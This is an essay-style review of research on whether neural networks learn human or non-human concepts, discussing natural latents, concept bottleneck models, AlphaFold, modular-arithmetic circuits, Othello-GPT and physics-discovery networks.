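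In the reverse case, the Actually Smart Hans problem, a network relies on features that hold up well in new cases but that people have no concept for, so people can use its predictions without understanding why they are right. Boge thinks the problem is worse if the network has only proxies for concepts, because a system with real concepts might be able to explain them to us.

He illustrates the difficulty with SciNet, a network that Raban Iten and colleagues trained to predict the motion of a pendulum. All the information had to pass through three units in the middle of the network. One came to track the pendulum's damping and another its spring constant, the two quantities a physicist would use, while the third did almost nothing. The team could recognise these quantities because they already knew what to compare the units with. Physicists would have no such quantities for comparison in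 an area where they lacked the right concepts.

SciNet shows that a network can form a useful quantity unprompted, but physicists already had both of these quantities, so it doesn't show that a network can form one people lack. Boge's evidence for features that people lack is images in which a change too slight for people to notice flips a network's answer. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this happens because networks use fragile features that still predict well on new images. So the problem is a realistic possibility, but Boge himself calls it contingent, since nothing about networks makes it inevitable.

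### Summaries that different minds could share

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued for a more hopeful view, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world lends itself to certain summaries, such as the temperature of a gas in place of the positions of its molecules, so a wide variety of minds will come to use roughly the same ones. If that is right, people and networks would share many concepts even if neither had learned from the other.

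In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that because babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, they must have largely identified its meaning before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between the internal representations of different networks, the kind of evidence that Barez and colleagues call fragile, and conclude that convergence is largely the default. They prove new theorems about when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's.

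The theorems concern latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that are not directly observed themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two photographs, X₁ and X₂, of the same car. The car is red or blue with equal probability. A separate coin toss for each photograph decides whether the photographer stands to the left or the right of the car. Alice explains the photographs by the car's colour, C.

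Her latent variable meets two conditions. The first is mediation: once we know the colour, neither photograph tells us anything more about the other. In symbols,

P(X₁, X₂ | C) = P(X₁ | C) × P(X₂ | C)

For a red car, the probability that both photographs show it from the left is 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. The other condition, redundancy, requires that each photograph alone determine the latent variable. The colour meets this condition too, because either photograph shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The side of the car shown in the first photograph meets neither, because the second photograph does not reveal it, and knowing it still leaves the photographs correlated through the car's colour.

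Suppose that Bob explains the photographs with a different variable, which combines the car's colour with the side of the first photograph. It mediates between the photographs just as Alice's does, and anyone who knows its value can work out the colour. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any mediating variable Bob might use. This is because any variable that mediates between two observations must contain all the information they share, and a redundant variable contains only information they share.

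They also prove the converse, that among mediating variables, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of either photograph as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for everything it shares with the other. Alice can therefore be sure of recovering her variable from whatever Bob chooses only if she can recover it from each photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition.

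Exact natural latents are rare outside invented examples, so it matters that the theorems allow some error. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any fair-sized chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant one.

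Wentworth and Lorell also calculate the error for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is almost redundant, because both batches nearly always give the same one. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem counts this error twice, so the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

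### From the theorem to a trained network

The guarantee can hold even if Bob has no concept of colour. When he uses the whole photograph as his latent variable, the car's colour is a function of that variable, but the colour may be as tangled in it as an object's identity is in the signals leaving the retina. To show that a network represents colour, researchers would still have to show coactivation and a functional role.

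The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Bob can recover Alice's variable from his own, but Alice cannot work out from the colour which side the photographer stood on in the first picture. Similarly, a network could contain every natural latent that people use and many further distinctions that they do not, so the theorems do not rule out non-human concepts.

The theorem also requires that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, divide them up in the same way, and both use variables that mediate. A network that only labels pictures as sweaters or shoes does not predict the pictures, so it is unclear how the theorem would apply. The guarantee fails in exactly the cases that worry Boge, where a network predicts something better than people do, because its predictions then differ from theirs.

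A natural latent also does not always exist. If one does, Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use it. It is the smallest variable that explains what the observations share, which suits a system that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest variable that can still be worked out if any one observation is lost, which suits a system that cannot rely on every input. These reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuition and do not prove that training leads systems to use natural latents. Explaining how a system represents the colour of one car also falls well short of explaining how it represents colour in general. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* raises the question of what makes separate cases instances of redness, but leaves it for later and proves a theorem about combining probability distributions.

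### Explanatory optimism

If networks form concepts that nobody has, people might still be able to learn them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "alien concept" only for concepts that matter to a machine's computation and that people could never understand. If there is a pattern behind AlphaGo's move 37, it could be non-human without being alien, since Go players may yet learn it.

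Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are few or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system with "implicit explanatory knowledge", which roughly means that the system generalises because it has learned real structure rather than just memorised its data. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people to take as long as they need and to use good explanations, notes and other tools. Both apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

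They acknowledge that they give no arguments for the principle. They state it because mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causes, seems hopeless if even the weak form is false. That makes the principle well worth testing, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper contains material for an argument that there should be something to explain in a network that generalises. Such a network must have found regularities in its data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. But a description can be short without being intelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original and no easier to understand.

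They also compare the principle to the universality of computers, following the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps human understanding is universal in a similar way. People can follow a network's calculations with pencil and paper, though a billion multiplications would take about 32 years at one a second. The person would then have the network's answer but might have no idea why it was the answer. We already know every operation a network performs, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise, and that knowledge has not made networks intelligible. The comparison supports the principle only if understanding a system is as universal as simulating it, which is what the principle was meant to establish.

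The best support would be a record of successful explanations. Researchers have worked out the algorithms inside some networks, but they tend to start with networks that look manageable. Their tools are also biased towards some kinds of structure. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few features, so it will describe a network in those terms even if others would be better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that tools have this bias. Citing Andrews on the theory-free ideal, they argue that researchers need assumptions to explain a network, just as a network needs them to learn.

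A failure to explain a network would hardly refute the strong form, since a later attempt might succeed. The weak form is easier to test once researchers decide how to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. By that measure, a rule that affects one answer in ten thousand would hardly count, even if it made the network deceive someone.

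## Comparing systems built with and without human concepts

Giving the same task to two systems, only one of them built with human concepts, is a better test of what theory contributes than Andrews's two case studies. Particle physics has an unusually clean example of this comparison.

### Masses and momenta

Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, trained networks to find a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson in simulated LHC collisions. The boson decays in steps into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. A pair of top quarks decays into the same particles, but the particles' momenta can distinguish the two cases.

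The team described each collision in two ways. The low-level description has 21 numbers, mainly the momentum and direction of each observed particle or jet, plus the missing momentum and a tag for jets that probably came from bottom quarks. From these, physicists calculate seven masses. If a particle A decays into B and C, then, in units where the speed of light is 1,

m_A² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

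If a particle decays into two very light particles that fly off in opposite directions with 60 GeV of energy each, their momenta cancel, so the original particle had a mass of 120 GeV. If the heavy boson is present, the combined mass of its decay products should cluster around 425 GeV, the value the team set in the simulation.

Baldi and colleagues trained shallow networks, with one hidden layer, and deep ones, with five. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random signal collision above a random background collision, so a score of 0.5 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect.

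| Network | 21 low-level numbers | 7 designed masses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Because physicists calculate the masses from the low-level numbers, adding them saves a network some work but gives it no new information about the collision. This mattered more for the shallow network, whose score rose by 0.083, than for the deep one, whose score rose by 0.005. The masses also leave out useful information, since the deep network's score fell from 0.885 to 0.800 when the low-level numbers were removed. In a search with 100 signal collisions among about 1,000 others, the deep network would have an expected significance of 4.9σ with the low-level numbers alone and 3.6σ with the masses alone. Physicists usually require 5σ before they announce a discovery.

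Depth mattered more than size. A shallow network with 10,000 hidden units still reached only 0.790 on the low-level numbers.

To see whether the deep network had worked out mass for itself, Baldi and colleagues compared the collisions that each kind of network selected. The deep network favoured the same mass values as a shallow network trained on the masses, but it also kept signal collisions from regions where background dominates. They think it probably found the region that physicists had identified and some further distinctions. That is plausible, but the evidence is only which collisions the network selected, and nobody switched off parts of the network to see whether any of them represented mass. The low-level inputs also depend on the concepts of jets and electrons, as AXOL1TL's inputs do, and the collisions came from a simulator that physicists wrote.

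The difference was much smaller in a second task, which involved supersymmetric particles. Some of these particles escape undetected, leaving physicists with too little information to reconstruct the masses, so physicists have put great effort into designing substitute variables. The deep network scored 0.872 with the low-level numbers, 0.865 with the designed variables and 0.876 with both, and the shallow network was close behind. In this task, the designed variables captured nearly all the useful information that the deep network extracted from the low-level numbers.

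*Deep Learning and its Application to LHC Physics* (2018) reports that in several studies, deep networks with low-level inputs outperformed shallow networks with designed inputs. These comparisons change both the network and the inputs, so they are less informative than the table above, which separates the two.

### Go without human games

Human concepts can also enter a system through examples of what people do. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which received the rules but no human games or advice about how to play.

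AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. Training adjusts the network to predict the game's eventual winner and the move the search chose. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

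After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The score overstates the disadvantage of learning from human examples, because the two programs also differed in design. David Silver's team at DeepMind made a fairer comparison with AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and search as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and included handmade inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

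The team also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse.

AlphaGo Zero discovered many joseki through self-play. These are the standard corner sequences that people worked out over centuries, though the program later came to prefer some variations that professionals did not usually play. It was surprisingly slow to master ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn early. Since the program had no human games to copy, the joseki are good evidence that its play converged with human play. Determining whether the network also has the matching concepts requires examining its internals, as researchers later did with AlphaZero in chess.

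"Without human knowledge" is also slightly too strong, because people supplied the rules and scoring and presented the board as a grid to a convolutional network. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value, and used it to turn each position into as many as eight training examples.

The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios, took the result to suggest that reinforcement learning systems, which learn from the outcomes of their own actions, can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. Go suits this approach unusually well because its exact rules let a program generate as many games as it needs and determine with certainty who won each one, whereas nobody can produce knee X-rays this way.

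### Answers that must pass through named concepts

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to do the same. The first part of the network, g, turns an X-ray x into scores ĉ for ten such signs. The second part, f, turns the scores into a grade ŷ:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

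Since f receives only the ten scores and not the X-ray, a doctor who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that score and get a new grade. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten scores with the radiologists' own values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The two parts can learn separately, with f trained on the true concept labels, or in sequence, with f trained on the scores that g produces. They can also learn jointly, by minimising

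loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts

A small λ allows the scores to drift away from the concepts they are named after if that improves the answer.

On the knees, the joint bottleneck had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 19.9%. With separate training, the bottleneck's error rose to 24.0%.

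The knees were a favourable case, because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define it. A bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the knee data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds, the best result was an error rate of 16.2%, from a network that predicted the attributes as a side task but did not have to use them to name the species. The attributes evidently helped the network learn, and the bottleneck's extra errors came from having to predict the species from the attributes alone.

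Bottlenecks also made fewer errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, against 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that another set of concepts might not give this protection.

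They also checked how much of this an ordinary network learns without being trained to. A probe trained to read the bird attributes from its activations was wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks' own scores. The ordinary network therefore contained much of the information, though in a less accessible form.

The results of these comparisons depend on what counts as accuracy. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests several designs on nine datasets and notes that the differences between them shrink when main-task accuracy is averaged with concept accuracy. Main-task accuracy alone is the better measure of how much a bottleneck reduces accuracy on that task.

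### Leakage

A bottleneck's scores are usually graded numbers rather than yes or no. For example, a network might give "black wing" a score of 0.81 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Both birds have black wings, but the second part of the network can use the difference in scores to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage, because the score carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

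In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the accuracy on the bird photographs the attributes could explain. They gave classifiers the attributes a human annotator had marked for each photograph, and the best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. A concept bottleneck model reached 72.6%. The concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes on a vector as well as a score for each concept, reached 76.9%.

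The 37.5% figure is not a strict upper limit. Only one annotator labeled each photograph, sometimes making mistakes, and a network can detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the figure is so much lower that the network probably relies heavily on something besides the attributes.

Graded scores explain little of the gap. A simple classifier recovered the species 69.0% of the time from the bottleneck's scores alone, and 68.5% of the time when every score was rounded to yes or no. The labels are a better explanation. Koh and colleagues tried to remove noise by giving every bird of a species the same attributes. A network can therefore recognise the species by any cue and output its typical attributes, including those of parts that are out of sight. In principle, it could match every label without detecting any of the attributes in the photograph. The species-wide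 labels match annotators' judgements of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet the bottleneck agreed with those labels almost 95% of the time. Such high concept accuracy is a warning sign that the network may be inferring attributes from the species.

Saralajew and colleagues then restricted how much of the image each score could depend on. Species could be predicted from the scores with 72% accuracy when each score could draw on the whole image, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Most of the extra information therefore came from outside the small area where a person would look for the attribute, although tiny patches also made the attributes harder to recognise.

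Even with small patches, the network did not always use the relevant part of the bird. Under species-wide labels, its scores for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time, because it often used the head instead. Labels for individual photographs raised this to 46%. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

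A unit that people have named "red wing" and trained on red-wing labels may still fail Freiesleben's coactivation condition, and so not represent the concept, because it responds to a species that usually has red wings rather than to the wings themselves. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage may be necessary if the list of concepts is incomplete. But when there is leakage, a birdwatcher who corrects the wing score is changing a number that the rest of the network uses as evidence about the species.

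### Geometry in AlphaFold

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how they built geometry as well as biology into AlphaFold 2. If amino acid A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates its information about each pair of amino acids by way of a third, a step called a triangle update. A later stage treats each amino acid's backbone as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and its calculations guarantee that rotating the whole protein does not change the predicted shape. Jumper and colleagues credit this built-in geometry with making the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known structures.

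Three years later, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed much of it. AlphaFold 3 has no rigid bodies, no guarantee about rotation and no penalties for impossible bonds. During training, the team adds random noise to the atoms' positions, and the network learns to recover the originals. It has to learn how neighbouring atoms fit together to remove a little noise, and the overall shape to remove a lot. The system still processes pairs of amino acids with triangle updates in 48 blocks, and it still uses alignments of related proteins, though less heavily.

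Part of the reason was that AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, drugs and metal ions. Rigid bodies designed for amino acids work well for proteins, but they make it more complicated to model molecules in general.

Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 improved accuracy on single proteins and on complexes of several, and outside comparisons also found improvements. In *M-DeepAssembly*, which tests 164 proteins with more than one compact domain, the average similarity to the true structure is 0.610 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.645 for AlphaFold 3, where 1 is a perfect match. Feldman (2025) found AlphaFold 3 more accurate than AF2Complex, a specialised relative of AlphaFold 2, on 972 protein complexes. These results don't show that dropping the geometry caused the improvement, because the training changed too. More direct evidence comes from experiments on AlphaFold 2 itself, where the developers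 found that removing most of the complexity of the final stage reduced accuracy only modestly.

AlphaFold 3 also introduced new errors. In a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, even though the network had received reference structures with the correct handedness. Its predicted atoms sometimes overlap, and it can predict ordered structure for stretches of protein that have none. To reduce that last problem, the team trained it partly on predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model, so that it would learn to draw such stretches as loose loops, as the older model does.

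Good predictions do not require a grasp of the underlying chemistry. EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3's predictions been validated?* describes a test in which researchers mutated binding sites so that molecules such as ATP could no longer attach. AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecules there. The geometry missing from AlphaFold 3 may not be the cause. AlphaFold 2 was not designed to place such molecules, so the two systems can't be compared on this test.

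Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) went further in *SimpleFold*, removing the pair information, the triangle updates and the alignments. Their model uses standard transformer blocks, the general-purpose components of language models, and learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples. They report results competitive with leading systems. However, their largest model learned from about nine million structures predicted by earlier programs and only about 160,000 determined by experiment. AlphaFold 2 produced many of the predictions, so the geometry built into its design could reach SimpleFold through them, much as doctors' concepts reach Netty through the labels. SimpleFold is strong evidence that a network can do without this geometry in its design, but it does not show that the network could have learned as well from experimentally determined structures alone.

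### Little data and a correct theory

Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck ought to help. Each input consists of d numbers, and people name k concepts. The concepts are linear functions of the input plus some noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus some noise. For large samples,

excess error with bottleneck ÷ excess error without ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

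Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible predictor, σ_C² is the noise in the concepts, and σ_Y² is the noise in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, and noise of 0.1 in the concepts and 1 in the answer, the bound is 0.11 ÷ 1.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error of the model without a bottleneck. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the bound rises to about a half.

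In this setting, excess error shrinks for both models with more examples, so the bottleneck's advantage matters most when data are scarce. The calculation also assumes that the input affects the answer only through the named concepts, which is nearly true of the knee grades. When this assumption is false, the bottleneck causes an error that more data cannot remove, and a model without a bottleneck will eventually be more accurate. Baldi's team had 11 million simulated collisions, enough for a deep network to find information missing from the seven masses.

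A theory that suits one target can also be wrong for the next. The seven masses are useful because they follow the decay steps of one hypothetical boson. A particle that decayed differently might leave no peak in any of them, and a search limited to those variables could miss it, just as a trigger that assumes prompt decays can miss a long-lived particle. Supplying the concepts alongside the low-level data avoids most of this risk. Doing so did not hurt performance in Baldi's experiments, and in the bird experiments, learning the attributes as a side task gave the lowest error.

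## Experiments on small systems whose rules are known

Nobody has a complete list of the quantities that determine how a protein folds, so it is hard to say whether AlphaFold 3 tracks the right ones. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on data generated from rules they know exactly. They can then compare each network's internal variables with the ones a person would use.

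### Adding on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Mathematicians call this modular addition and write it as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). We can do it by combining rotations. Each hour is 30° on a clock face, so 10 is a turn of 300° and 3 is a turn of 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full circle plus 30°, or 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, describe a network that adds in much the same way. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, and trained on 30% of the possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

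The trained network places each number on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle

θₐ = 360° × k × a ÷ 113

and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It combines the values for the two inputs, a and b, using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

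One circle would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, as on an ordinary clock, the right answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. Both of Freiesleben's conditions, coactivation and functional role, therefore seem to hold. Nobody gave the network circles or even the order of the numbers, so this is good evidence that it converged on a piece of human mathematics. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports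 the same trigonometric identities in a very different system, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, which they called the pizza. They called the earlier method the clock. The pizza method averages the two numbers' points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 12 + 1, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 all lie on the line through the centre that passes between 12 and 1 at one end and between 6 and 7 at the other. Each answer has its own line, so the network can work out the answer by finding which line's surrounding slice contains the midpoint.

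Using the midpoint to find the sum fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The network reduces these errors by using several circles. In one case, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together gave it 91.4%.

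The method a network learned depended on its design. A transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the input, can easily do the multiplication that the clock requires. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock, while those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza. Many learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for later work.

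Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and the pizza. They examined all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, including those in two networks that Zhong's team had published. In the first layer, the supposed clock network had the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network. The two designs were almost indistinguishable across hundreds of trained networks, and the team concludes that the pure clock does not arise naturally.

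They also tested a design that receives the two numbers side by side without first adding their vectors. It formed a doughnut-shaped surface, which they count as the same kind of representation because flattening it in the right way gives the disc. So whether the networks converge depends partly on how abstractly we describe them. The networks in this comparison all store numbers as positions on circles, but the result does not cover the networks that used lines or other curves.

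### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar geometry in three language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B), using sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with circles on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 7 and 17 are at different points on the line but at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers.

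To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with values calculated from the helix for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's own activations for the right number. The helix therefore carries most of the information that GPT-J uses to add. It worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, raising the score by 5.2 out of a possible 7.9, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models add by rotating the helix, as in the clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers.

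Nothing about adding modulo 113 favors tens, but language models learn from text in which people write numbers in base ten. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model the team examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in web text. The periods remained when the team replaced each number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies. So a model can pick up this pattern solely from how often people write each number.

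A harder test is whether a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can identify a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer trained on the original text. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger. The result was also at chance for the transformer trained on the randomised numbers. The periodic pattern alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has a usable concept of the last digit.

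Inheritance explains the shared pattern better than convergent evolution, the term Fu and colleagues use, because the models all learned from text that people wrote in base ten. The researchers did find usable remainders in models trained only on sums, but only when the numbers were long enough to need several symbols. Even then, people had chosen to make the symbols stand for blocks of up to three decimal digits.

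### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves such as "D3, E3". The model received a separate symbol for each square but no information about the board's layout, the discs or their colours.

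Othello-GPT's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It could not have memorised all the games, because a version trained without the quarter of possible games that begin with one particular opening move still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The team concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

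They then changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that could never occur in a legal game. This shows that the model uses the information the probe detects.

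In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc on the same board by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for probes that classified discs as black or white. The rules are the same for both players, so the model can work out the legal moves from which discs are "mine" and which are "theirs", without using their color. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so no single direction in the activations represents black.

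The new directions also made the intervention much simpler. The team changed the owner of a disc by adding the matching direction to the model's activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Othello-GPT represents the board by whether each piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, a distinction that every Othello player knows. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have missed this and concluded that the model had no representation of the board, or one nothing like a person's. A poor fit with one human concept is therefore weak evidence that a system uses a non-human one.

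*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar mistake about networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Researchers had analysed these networks with a tool suited to addition, which made the networks seem to use all possible frequencies. They therefore thought the method for multiplication was harder to interpret than the one for addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if we write each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, because 8 leaves a remainder of 3. So 4 × 3 is 2⁵, or 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. Reordering the numbers by their exponents left only a few frequencies.

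Later work on Othello-GPT supports the main result but suggests that high probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the board is predictable without working out which discs have flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a baseline that ignores flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the model seems to track the flips.

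*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer version also contains a linear representation of the board, but does not use it to choose moves. That version meets the condition of coactivation but not functional role. Even the full model may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identifies all the legal moves in a layer before the one where its representation of the board is complete.

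### Planets and pendulums

Mars sometimes appears from Earth to stop and move backwards for a few weeks, although it always moves in the same direction as seen from the Sun. Raban Iten and colleagues, whose SciNet network recovered two properties of a pendulum, also tested whether it would represent the planets' motion as seen from the Sun (*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, 2018). They gave it simulated angles of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth and trained it to predict later ones. It predicted them with an error below 0.4%, and its two internal variables were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

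*Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019), a review, presents this as a network constructing the Sun-centred model with no background knowledge. But Iten's team had required the internal variables to change at a steady rate, which is true of the angles seen from the Sun but not of those seen from Earth. The network still had to find variables that met this requirement, but the requirement supplied a large part of Copernicus's idea. The requirement may not be essential, since *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) recovered the same kind of variables with a method that learns the equations for how they change instead of assuming a steady rate.

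SciNet also stored mixtures of the two angles rather than each angle separately. If both angles grow steadily, their sum and difference also change steadily, and either pair contains the same information. The training did not favor the separate angles an astronomer would use.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret a 2022 experiment by Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University. They trained networks on videos of moving objects, including a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists usually describe its motion with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The method found a similar number of variables, but they did not match the textbook ones. Two seemed to correspond loosely to the angles, and the team could not identify the others.

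The network's unidentified variables may describe the familiar set of possible states in unfamiliar coordinates, rather than represent non-human concepts. Four numbers can be encoded as four others in infinitely many ways without losing information, and nearly all of these encodings would look unfamiliar. To show that the network had found a new concept, researchers would need evidence that its variables were useful for something beyond reconstructing and predicting the videos, such as stating a simpler law.

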